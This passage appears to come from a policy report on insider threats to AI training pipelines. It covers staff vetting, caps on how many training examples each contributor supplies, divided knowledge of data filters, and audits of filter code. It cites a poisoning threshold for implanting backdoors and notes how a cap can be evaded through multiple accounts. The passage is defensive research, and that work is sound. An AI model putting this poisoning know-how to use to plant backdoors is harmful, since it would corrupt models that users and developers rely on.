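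Two-person approval also depends on whether the approvers can be trusted, and private companies cannot investigate staff as governments do. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form modelled on the one US agencies use for clearances, interviews for the most sensitive jobs, and new checks every 13 to 18 months. But they doubt that private vetting is good enough against the attackers they consider, and suggest that governments may need to help. They also ask whether laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they want.

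The sensitivity levels depend on a person's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. A contractor who writes post-training examples may have access to neither and could be assigned a low level despite directly influencing the model. Developers could fix this by also considering a person's influence over data, but full background checks on thousands of contractors in many countries are unrealistic.

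A limit on how many examples each person can contribute would rely less on vetting. In the *SilentCall* experiments, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor. If no contributor could supply more than 100 examples, an attacker would need at least eight accomplices or false identities for that kind of attack. Other behaviours may take fewer examples to implant, and the limit fails if one person can open many accounts. Even so, it would make an attack harder to organise and easier to notice.

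Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of the training-data filters among separate teams, so that no insider can learn how to get past all of them. They acknowledge that this secrecy may produce worse filters and gives power to the few people who understand the whole system. Those people could remove a political viewpoint or a competitor's work from the training data, and hardly anyone would be able to tell. Executives are a particular concern because they can often override security rules.

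Separating duties would reduce this risk. Under Clark and Wilson's model, the person who certifies a procedure may not run it, and a developer could likewise bar the people who build a filter from approving it or granting exceptions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that developers continuously verify everyone's access to the training pipeline, with no exemption for executives. An outside auditor could inspect the filter's code in confidence, keep its hash, and later check that the developer had used the same version. The auditor would also need to see a sample of what the filter removed, because matching hashes would not show whether the approved filter was slanted.
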